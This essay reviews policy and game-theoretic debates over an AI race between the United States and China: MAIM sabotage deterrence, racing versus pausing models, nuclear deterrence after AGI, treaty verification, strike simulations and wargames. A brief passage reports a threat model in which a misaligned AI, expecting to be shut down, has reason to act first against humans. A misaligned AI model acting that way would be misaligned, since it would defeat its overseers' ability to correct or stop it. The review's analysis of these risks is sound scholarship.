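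Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also think the line can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. The generals haven't defined "sufficiently", yet no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Courts also routinely apply words like "reasonable". Governments could start with a vague red line, talk regularly about specific developments, and use mild sabotage as a warning if talking failed.

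The power grid is an imperfect comparison, though. A country can easily refrain from attacking another's grid, and it would know if it had attacked. AI companies, by contrast, have a commercial reason to automate as much of their research as they can. If AI's share of the work rose from 80 percent to 90 and then to 99, outsiders would struggle to say when the recursion began, and the company might too. Deterrence would have to make many private companies stop short of something they already plan to do.

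David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that states could agree on an earlier red line if a recursion proved too late a warning. An earlier line would be safer, but it would forbid more of the research that leads to useful AI.

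### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a government might not dare to act even if it saw its rival cross a clear line. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and firing missiles at a data center would presumably be riskier. Chinese leaders might decide to accept the risk of American superintelligence instead.

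The attack might also fail, since a company could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or build underground. A threat to risk nuclear war for an attack that probably won't work isn't very credible, and the leading state could make it even less credible by strengthening its defenses and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they don't think it's obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about red lines.

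Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several related objections, but they don't directly answer the point that nuclear threats could deter the sabotage itself. They say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. They also think officials will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defense, as they grasp the stakes. This would make it easier for a government to justify an attack at home and to its allies, but it wouldn't stop the victim from retaliating. Their own example of the power grid weakens their case, because if vague nuclear threats can protect a grid from hackers, they might protect data centers as well.

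MAIM is probably most credible when it threatens the least escalatory forms of sabotage. A state can hack a training run and deny it, and the victim may prefer to avoid a crisis. But covert sabotage is also least likely to stop a well-funded project for long. Bombing might stop it for longer, but a threat to bomb another nuclear power is hard to believe. MAIM can work only if some option in between does enough damage to matter without being too dangerous for leaders to risk.

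### Whether sabotage would start the war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would cause the war it is meant to prevent. In a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats, they describe each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and call the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's scenario, Washington suspects that Beijing is about to attack because it thinks America is close to superintelligence, so Washington attacks first, and Beijing can anticipate this reasoning.

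This is a pre-emptive attack in the strict sense. It can happen even if no one is close to superintelligence, as long as each government believes the other might think someone is.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and nothing is done to help them cooperate. A country such as Russia, whose own AI program is weak, might choose a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A ladder of smaller measures would give it other options and a way to show its alarm before it became desperate.

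Much of this dispute is about what leaders would do without MAIM. If they would eventually attack anyway, an agreed system of limited sabotage could save many lives. But if they wouldn't, teaching them to see a rival's training runs as a threat to their survival could create a new danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people currently regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither government yet behaves as if it expected a sudden strategic defeat. This favors the critics for now, but their case would be weaker if either government became convinced that a recursion was under way.

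### What the formal models assume

Several researchers have tried to work out what rational states would do in an AGI race by assigning payoffs to the states' choices. Their conclusions range from constant sabotage to a voluntary moratorium, largely because they assume different payoffs.

#### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline rate and accelerating, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. The first to get AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 1 − *x* and the other's falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives, which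 represents misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, the game is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 percent, so that accelerating alone brings a gain of 2. A country's average payoffs would be as follows:

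| Shared cost *c* | Country's own choice | Payoff if rival holds back | Payoff if rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold back | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, though both countries would get more if both held back. With a cost of 3, a country should hold back if it is at least 67 percent confident that its rival will. Trust and inspections can help when the cost is 3, but when it is 1, a country would accelerate even if it knew its rival was holding back.

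Both countries accelerating is always a stable outcome in this model, however great the damage. The damage is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate loses nothing by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues mention that the results could change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. In the example, if the damage were 3 when one country accelerated and 6 when both did, holding back would be the better choice in every case.

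They also consider a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. When the gain from racing exceeds the cost, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets nearer. If the cost is 1 and the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, cooperation requires that holding back together yield at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield at least 1 more. When the cost exceeds the gain, cooperation gets easier as AGI gets nearer.

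The chance of AGI in each round of this model is fixed, so accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. The results are therefore about racing, and are little evidence about whether faster progress is dangerous in itself. The model also leaves out preventive attacks, because the countries suffer the consequences of their risks only after AGI exists.

#### Sabotage as an equilibrium

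Root's model includes sabotage as one of the choices. In the simplest version, the United States and China play a single round. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. This outcome follows from the assumption that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For that assumption to hold, a country must gain more than it loses from sabotage even when its rival is doing the same, which might be true of hacking but is much less plausible for bombing.

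Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the two countries more competitive and the situation less stable. Pre-emptive strikes are destabilizing because a country that waits may be struck first. Repeated rounds often have the opposite effect, because players can reward cooperation and punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that patient countries can cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

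In the equilibrium of Root's basic game, the two countries sabotage each other and end up with less growth than they could have had. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope for peace instead, expecting the threat of sabotage alone to discourage bids for dominance.

#### When states would choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to stop racing. In their model, each of two states can race to superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced loses control 15 percent of the time, while one that paused never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

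When two equally capable states compete in a contest where the loser gets nothing and a small lead makes a big difference, each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause. According to the model's formulas, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Whether the states race depends on *C*, which is how much worse losing control is than losing the race, divided by how much better winning the race is than losing it. Both will race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

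A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser still gets 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty about who will win also makes pausing easier. If a state's lead predicts the winner half as well, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Unequal states can behave differently. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause once *C* passes 1.4, even if its rival is racing. The follower will keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. In such a case, the United States would be more willing to pause than China.

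The result depends on the assumption that *C* can be larger than the value of winning. This is reasonable if loss of control could mean human extinction, though leaders may not see it that way. Roussel and colleagues cite evidence that concern is growing, including opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But signing a declaration is weak evidence that a government considers a catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good.

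The model also includes no penalty for delay. If both states pause, one of them still wins eventually and gets the full benefit, however late. Anyone who thinks delay leads to deaths will want to subtract something for it. If a joint pause lowered each equally matched state's payoff by 0.1, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. A moratorium would also be harder to justify if it removed only part of the danger, rather than all of it as the model assumes.

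### Other ways to prevent an attack

Karl Mueller, a contributor to the Perry World House volume, distinguishes three ways to avert an attack on an AI program. A state can convince a rival that an attack would fail (denial), that the rival would suffer too much in return (punishment), or that the rival would be safe without attacking (reassurance). A state can combine these approaches, but they sometimes conflict. For example, new missiles that make retaliation more certain can also make a rival feel less safe.

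Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on denial. It draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If it could survive a period in which a rival had better AI, it would have less reason to attack that rival, and the rival would have less to gain by attacking it. The strategy is meant to work no matter who gets to AGI first or how fast.

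In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and his coauthors want data centers to stay vulnerable so that no one can make a secure bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller propose nearly the opposite, that the United States protect its AI industry so that no one is tempted to attack it. Both ideas have Cold War precedents, since the superpowers accepted that their cities were vulnerable but protected the weapons they would use to retaliate. Data centers are hard to class with either the cities or the weapons, because the same building could run hospital software one month and be used to design weapons the next.

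Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Above all, it would make its data centers, infrastructure and society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of nuclear deterrence, which in his view kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, making a first strike pointless.

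He doesn't expect promises alone to accomplish much, because the two countries trust each other too little. His plan is based on the belief that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and unevenly, with some fields and industries changing long before others. No single step would then give a country the chance to dominate the rest. Slow testing and production would also give others time to respond.

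But a thousand small steps could fit into a few months if AI systems were doing the research. Mazarr grants that governments might act rashly if they believed a sudden shift was coming, and that his assessment could change if one decisive threshold appeared. Resilience would help a country in that case too, which gives his plan an advantage over one that works only if leaders read each other's intentions correctly.

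### What MAIM would do to the speed of AI

If MAIM worked, it would slow AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it may postpone superintelligence, though they say their measures are meant to stabilize progress, not halt it. How much people would lose depends on where states drew the red line. If they forbade only fully automated AI research, companies could still improve the models that help scientists design drugs, and most near-term medical benefits might survive, but the cures Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring would come later. A line drawn early enough to be safe and easy to check would hold back much more.

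Successful sabotage would also delay AI, but it would wreck equipment and make the rival more suspicious. If the rival retaliated, the result could be a war that nobody would have fought over the AI project alone. This risk has to be weighed against any wars MAIM prevents, and it depends on how often leaders would misjudge either a project or the response to an attack.

The threat of sabotage could also speed up AI development. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack. Leaders who expected sabotage within a year could slow down and negotiate, but they could also drop their safety tests and try to finish in six months.

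## Theory: whether a faster or a slower transition is more dangerous

A state that drops its safety tests to finish before its rivals attack will reach AGI sooner. Two contributors to the Perry World House volume disagree about whether reaching AGI sooner makes war more likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long wait for AGI is more dangerous than a quick arrival, while Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, thinks the danger comes from speed.

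### A long wait or a fast race

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe. If neither can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, both assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps fears a similar "pre-AGI zone", in which each government suspects that the other is close to a breakthrough and can't check. The longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous mistake.

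She also hopes that AGI will remove some of the uncertainty once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's politics, or how a proxy conflict might spread. If rivals' simulations produced similar results, the two sides would be less likely to misread each other.

Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition is already making companies careless. Some used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage expects armed forces to behave similarly, because being more careful than the enemy will come to seem too great a disadvantage.

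One result could be a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Each side's automated systems would react to the other's moves, escalating the fighting before anyone understood what was happening. Another result could be a preventive attack on a rival's AI. Brundage notes that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of new ideas, diplomacy and talks between armed forces. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

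Most of Brundage's evidence is about companies, and it supports his claim about carelessness better than his claim about war. It is also more about racing than about speed. Kreps relies on an analogy with the early Cold War, whose crises had causes besides uncertainty, such as the division of Germany and Korea.

Her argument also depends on how dangerous each year would be. Suppose the ambiguous period would last 20 years, with a 0.5 percent chance each year of a war over AI, for a total risk of 9.5 percent. If faster progress cut the period to five years, the total risk would fall as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 2 percent. At 3 percent a year, the total would rise to 14 percent. Neither writer estimates the yearly risk, so we can't tell from their chapters which case is more realistic.

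Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but according to Rendall and colleagues, many people now expect it within a decade. If that forecast is right, there is less to gain from speeding up AI, because the wait is already shorter.

### Whether a race can be both fast and open

Kreps's defense of speed assumes that governments and leading companies could see roughly how well each other's models perform and how much compute goes into training them, even if the code stayed secret. She suggests that tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring electricity use could reveal this without intrusive inspections.

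But Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could be at a disadvantage, and China might decide that secrecy would help it get ahead. She therefore proposes moving towards openness in small steps that each side can verify. This is sensible, but a fast race leaves little time for small steps. Brundage notes that governments needed years to negotiate earlier arms control agreements and to do the research that made verification possible.

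The signs Kreps wants to rely on may also provide too little information. Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a data center is doing civilian or military work, though combining hardware and software checks might help. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, inspectors would have to look so closely that they might learn industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

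Faster progress also makes information go out of date sooner. If a government's information about a rival's AI is always six months old, it leaves out more of the rival's progress when capability grows faster, just as a fixed lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. The government could correct for this if it knew the rate of progress, but a rival might hide that too.

A fast, open transition could well be safer than a slow, secret one. But openness would also reduce ambiguity in a slow transition, so Kreps makes a good case for openness but a weaker one for speed. A policy that only removes obstacles to AI development would speed up the transition without making it more open, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make states more secretive.

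### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AGI

Governments would have less reason to fear either a long wait or a fast race if AGI couldn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon argues in the same volume that it probably couldn't, at least over a state with nuclear weapons.

Fearon's argument begins with the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. Even if AGI made a country's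 economy enormous, that country still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a defense that stopped nearly all of them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, in an operation that no one could rehearse realistically. Suppose the enemy had 200 weapons and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, at least one weapon would survive 87 percent of the time. Even if the chance of destroying each weapon were 99.9 percent, at least one would survive 18 percent of the time. In reality, a single flaw could spoil much of the attack, and Fearon doubts that AGI could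 reliably estimate the odds.

The defender can make the attacker's problem harder by building decoys and moving its weapons at random. Even a superintelligence can't predict random moves it has no information about. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer.

An attacker might try to disable the enemy's command systems by hacking instead. This would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash leaders or the people who run these systems, but he suspects that we would then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

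He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm missile defenses. If missiles became useless, a state could send nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defenses.

Fearon concludes that coming second in a race to AGI would be much less disastrous than many writers assume, and that fear of losing the race doesn't justify an arms race or an attack. AGI could still help a country seize less important territory, but he guesses it would mostly help defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological weapons.

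This is a strong argument against the idea that AGI would automatically make its owner supreme, but it is weaker if the change is very fast. Several of Fearon's countermeasures would take years to build, and he accepts that their success would depend on how quickly states responded. Some would also be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or cause a war if someone found them, and a missile that needs no contact after launch may be impossible to call back. A slower transition would give states more time to protect their weapons in less alarming ways.

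Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence might find methods humans can't imagine. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but we can't use it to estimate how likely he is to be wrong.

### Mistaken beliefs about a first strike

Even if a disarming strike is impossible, leaders may not know that. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can actually do or how quickly it is coming. Brundage similarly warns that a government could feel it had to strike first if it believed, even on incomplete information, that a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

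Fearon partly agrees. He thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike calmly, because the risks would almost always outweigh the gains. He is more worried about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. His point about testing also implies that if no one can show that a first strike would work, it may be equally hard to convince a frightened government that it wouldn't.

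Mueller doesn't think false beliefs will usually lead to war. States are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and the harm a great-power war would do is obvious. For deterrence to fail, leaders would need to have a reason to attack and also believe that attacking was worth the risk. He does warn that clever leaders with reasonably good information have started major wars by making poor decisions. He advises the United States, while it is in the lead, not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But AI companies influence what people expect of AGI more than the government does, and exaggeration helps them attract investors.

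Rendall and colleagues weigh the reasons to fear a preventive war against the reasons to doubt it, and conclude that the effects of AGI on relations between states are very hard to predict. One of their reasons for doubt is leaders' ignorance. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's data centers, but they are also less likely to guard against losing control of their own AI.

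Losing control of AGI is the third danger of racing in their account, after being overtaken and starting a war. States in a race have less time to make AGI safe. Humans and a misaligned AI might also face their own security dilemma, in which people fear that the AI will take over, the AI expects people to shut it down, and each has a reason to act first.

The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should build a large lead so that it can later slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China wouldn't start a preventive war before the United States had built that lead. They also doubt that American leaders would use the lead to work on safety, and they think American talk of a race could push China into racing.

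Their case against racing doesn't depend on preventive war being likely, because losing control of superintelligence could be worse than a war. It is therefore a broader case for caution than Fearon's critics need, but it is less useful for estimating how often a race would end in war.

### When change outpaces diplomacy

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research. He worries that military technology would then change so quickly that the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear.

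In some cases there might be no peaceful arrangement that every state would want to keep. A state about to outmatch everyone else might be unable to promise credibly not to abuse its power, or new weapons might make nuclear retaliation impossible. Cotton-Barratt calls this fundamental instability. In other cases a good arrangement would exist, but leaders would fail to find it in time. They might misjudge who was stronger and hold out for better terms, or distrust an unfamiliar kind of agreement. He calls this failure to navigate, and thinks it is probably easier to reduce than fundamental instability, by informing leaders early and working out how states could share the power that AI brings.

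Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons applies mainly to the first danger. Leaders could still fail to find a peaceful arrangement even if every country kept its ability to retaliate.

Takeoff could also change what leaders want. Dictators might hope to rule without needing anyone's support. Elected leaders might come to think the next election would no longer decide their future. In both cases, public opposition to a war would restrain them less. People unsettled by rapid change might also become more nationalistic, which could make it harder for governments to accept limits on their sovereignty.

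Cotton-Barratt also argues that uncertainty about AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is a reason for concern. Someone who knew nothing about the details might think AI was as likely to divide the risk by ten as to multiply it by ten. If the risk is now 0.5 percent a year, it would become either 0.05 percent or 5 percent, and the average is about five times the current risk. This result depends on the equal odds, which are a guess, and Cotton-Barratt isn't confident in any particular estimate of the total risk.

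His argument is about how quickly things change during takeoff, not when takeoff begins. If AGI arrived in 2029 instead of 2031, governments would have two fewer years to prepare, but the takeoff itself might be no faster. It could even be slower, because there would be fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Evidence that a sudden takeoff is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that an earlier one is.

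### The war risks of slowing down

Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but finds it hard to identify policies that would produce one. He is more worried about temporary pauses, because the period after a pause could be more explosive.

According to Bostrom, if companies stopped training new models but chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. If the effective computing power available for training quadrupled every year, a three-year pause could end with developers using 64 times as much as before. In bargaining theory, sudden shifts in power are harder to settle peacefully than gradual ones, so such a pause could make war more likely even if everyone complied with it.

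A country that paused alone would risk losing its lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China would have less to fear from an American breakthrough during that time. But if China then pulled ahead, the United States would be the declining power and might consider an attack to recover its position. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use part of its lead for safety work with fewer side effects, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. That seems right for a short pause, but such a pause would leave little time to solve hard problems.

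An international ban could last longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and some kinds of AI research. Inspectors would monitor any collection of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, high-end Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

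The coalition would have to stop countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but they say countries could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. The draft's commentary lists freedom from a "protective response" as one reason to join, because members could own chips under supervision without others acting against them. A ban could therefore lead to an attack on a data center, which many people hope slower AI would prevent. An attack on a small country might not lead to a larger war, but one on China, Russia or the United States would be as dangerous as any other attack on a nuclear power.

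Brundage also includes military threats among the ways to enforce safety standards, but sees an important difference between enforcement and preventive war. Enforcement would respond to a breach of clear rules, whereas preventive wars become more likely when there are no rules. Clear rules should make surprise attacks less likely, and other countries might support action against an obvious violation. But a nuclear power that believed it was falsely accused would have the same reasons to retaliate as the target of a preventive war.

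False accusations of cheating are a serious possibility, and Bostrom lists accusations of cheating as one way an agreed pause could lead to conflict. *An International Agreement* would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's executive council approved each one by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so it appears that either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also run its own intelligence operations and could believe its spies instead of the inspectors.

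Checking compliance could become harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs a huge data center today would need less than half a percent as much computation in five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. If secret research continued, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, and a country that broke the agreement might succeed before others could respond. Destroying existing chips and closing the factories would give others more warning, but would also give up useful AI services.

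A pause could also shift AI development toward the military. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt national security work, which would move development out of civilian companies and into secret programs. To prevent this, the draft treaty also covers military data centers, though with less intrusive inspections. Those lighter inspections might make states more willing to sign but less confident that others are complying.

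None of this shows that a slowdown would be more likely to cause war than a race. Bostrom lists ways that a pause could go wrong without saying how likely each is, and some would be less likely under a carefully designed agreement. He suggests that if the United States and China were level as dangerous systems approached, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. This would need less enforcement than a ban lasting decades, because other countries would have less time to catch up.

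### How AI could help keep the peace

Slowing AI could also delay tools that make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that economic growth could encourage countries to become more liberal, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. Growth would probably help with disputes over resources, but it would do less for disputes over status or sovereignty. If one country grew much faster than its rivals, those rivals might also feel less secure. Fearon's argument makes this less worrying for nuclear powers, because a larger economy wouldn't let a rival conquer them.

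AI might also help leaders avoid mistakes, since it could track more information than a tired official. But Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many things no one can observe. There are also too few similar cases to show whether an AI's forecasts are better than a person's or badly misleading. This counts against both Kreps's hope that simulations will help rivals understand each other and the fear that AGI could plan a perfect first strike. Simulations may be more useful for narrower questions, such as how sanctions would affect trade. Kreps acknowledges that governments could trust them too much and that small errors could build up, so she wants armed forces to test such systems early.

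Better monitoring seems more promising. Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI inspectors could confirm a few agreed facts about a rival's program without revealing its other secrets. If that worked, it would address the objection that inspections expose too much and make Kreps's fast and open transition more realistic. AI could also help governments find compromises, or act as a neutral judge with the power to enforce a treaty, which might let states make credible promises that they can't make today. Both sides would have to trust the system, and Cotton-Barratt says we are a long way from AI they could trust.

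He expects the risk of war to rise before these tools are ready. He proposes developing them ahead of more dangerous uses of AI, starting with tools for arms inspections, negotiation and helping voters hold leaders to account. Governments could pay for this work without speeding up frontier AI in general. But if the tools turned out to need much more capable models, a pause would delay them too, and states would have to manage their rivalry without them for longer.

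## Simulations: strikes on computing power and crisis games

Theories of preventive attack and sabotage do not settle how much an attack would achieve or whether a government would order one. No war has been fought over superintelligence, so researchers use simulations. Some calculate how much time a state would gain by attacking a rival's compute. Others put people or AI systems in charge of imaginary governments and watch what they do.

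### How much time an attack would gain

In a 2026 quantitative model, attacks on compute delayed superintelligence in the United States or China by roughly one to five years. The delay was never more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

The modeler first forecasts how much compute each country will have. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 percent but falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the modeler assumes that the United States cuts off some of its imports, smuggling and remote access. The modeler also forecasts software progress, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Software improves faster with more compute, since researchers need it for experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research themselves. Compute and software together determine when a country reaches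 superintelligence. To simulate an attack, the modeler removes a share of the compute, runs the forecast again and compares the new dates with the original ones.

A minimal strike in this model hits either the largest data centers or the supply of new chips. A medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker also keeps attacking and destroys 90 percent of the new compute the victim installs each month.

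Destroying data centers alone makes little difference, even if the victim loses 90 percent of its compute, because it soon installs more than it lost. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every year. An attack leaves it with 10. If it still builds everything it had planned, it will have 110 units after one year, 310 after two and 710 after three, compared with 200, 400 and 800 without the attack. It would be ten months behind schedule after the first year but only two months behind after the third. The research it couldn't do in the meantime would add to the delay.

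An attack on the supply of new chips slows the growth of the victim's compute but leaves its existing compute intact. The delay can be long if the attack happens early, when most of the chips the victim will need don't exist yet, but it is very short once the victim has installed them. Attacking both supply and existing compute doesn't lengthen the longest possible delay by much, but it stays useful for longer than attacking supply alone. Only a maximal strike slows the victim drastically.

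An attacker would therefore gain the most time by striking early, when it has the least evidence that the rival is close to superintelligence. Leaders who struck early would risk war with a nuclear power over a forecast, and would have to convince their allies and their own public that the forecast was right. They would also be more likely to attack a project that was going to fail anyway.

The victim could recover some of the lost time by concentrating its remaining compute. The modeler assumes that a government could give the leading AI company 90 percent of that compute and of any added later, and that the company would use all of it for research. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company uses 12 of them for research, while the rest belongs to other companies or serves customers. An attack destroys 80 units. If the government gives the company 18 of the remaining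 20, its researchers have 6 more units than before the attack.

In the model, concentrating compute in the leading company almost cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a weaker attack, that company could end up with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. The modeler suggests that even a blockade of Taiwan might backfire on China in this way.

China has more reason than the United States to fear that its rival will reach superintelligence first, but it is in a worse position to attack. It would have more targets to destroy and fewer ways to reach them, and damage to the chip supply would hurt its own AI companies too. American retaliation could leave China further behind than it was before the attack.

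A leader who accepted these results would have less reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack if doing so would stop its decline, but in this model an attack only postpones it. Bargaining theory also gives most reason to worry about attacks that leaders expect to stay small, and here those gain the least time. To gain years, a state would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear power's homeland, perhaps repeatedly. Still, a leader who expected to lose everything next year might value three more years highly, and one who had never seen such a calculation might assume that a single raid would be enough.

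The attacker might also find it hard to use the time well. The victim would probably move its AI projects to protected sites under military control, and it would have a strong incentive to cheat on any inspections the attacker then demanded. An attacker that wanted time to make AI safe would have made cooperation on safety much harder.

These estimates depend heavily on the software forecast. The modeler assumes that AI will do more and more of the research, so algorithms improve very quickly and the victim needs fewer chips. If software progress were slower, or needed more large experiments, the same attack would cause a longer delay. The modeler also assumes that the victim keeps building at full speed. Investors and insurers might not want to pay for new data centers after an enemy bombed the old ones, though a government might pay instead.

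### People in the role of governments

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and AI companies in a race to "radically transformative AI". Each game has at least four roles, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. It reports that the companies typically sided with their own governments, and that the races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

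"Often" could mean a third of the games or nearly all. The word comes from an independent expert's interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who described the patterns they had noticed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on the same paper, uses "sometimes" instead.

Some other patterns are relevant to the theories of war. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left several powers in the game instead of one. Players very commonly stole each other's models and algorithms, which gives some support to analysts who expect spying to keep any lead short. When players used force earlier in the game, they mostly did so over Taiwan. As in the strike model, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. They also made the situation less stable.

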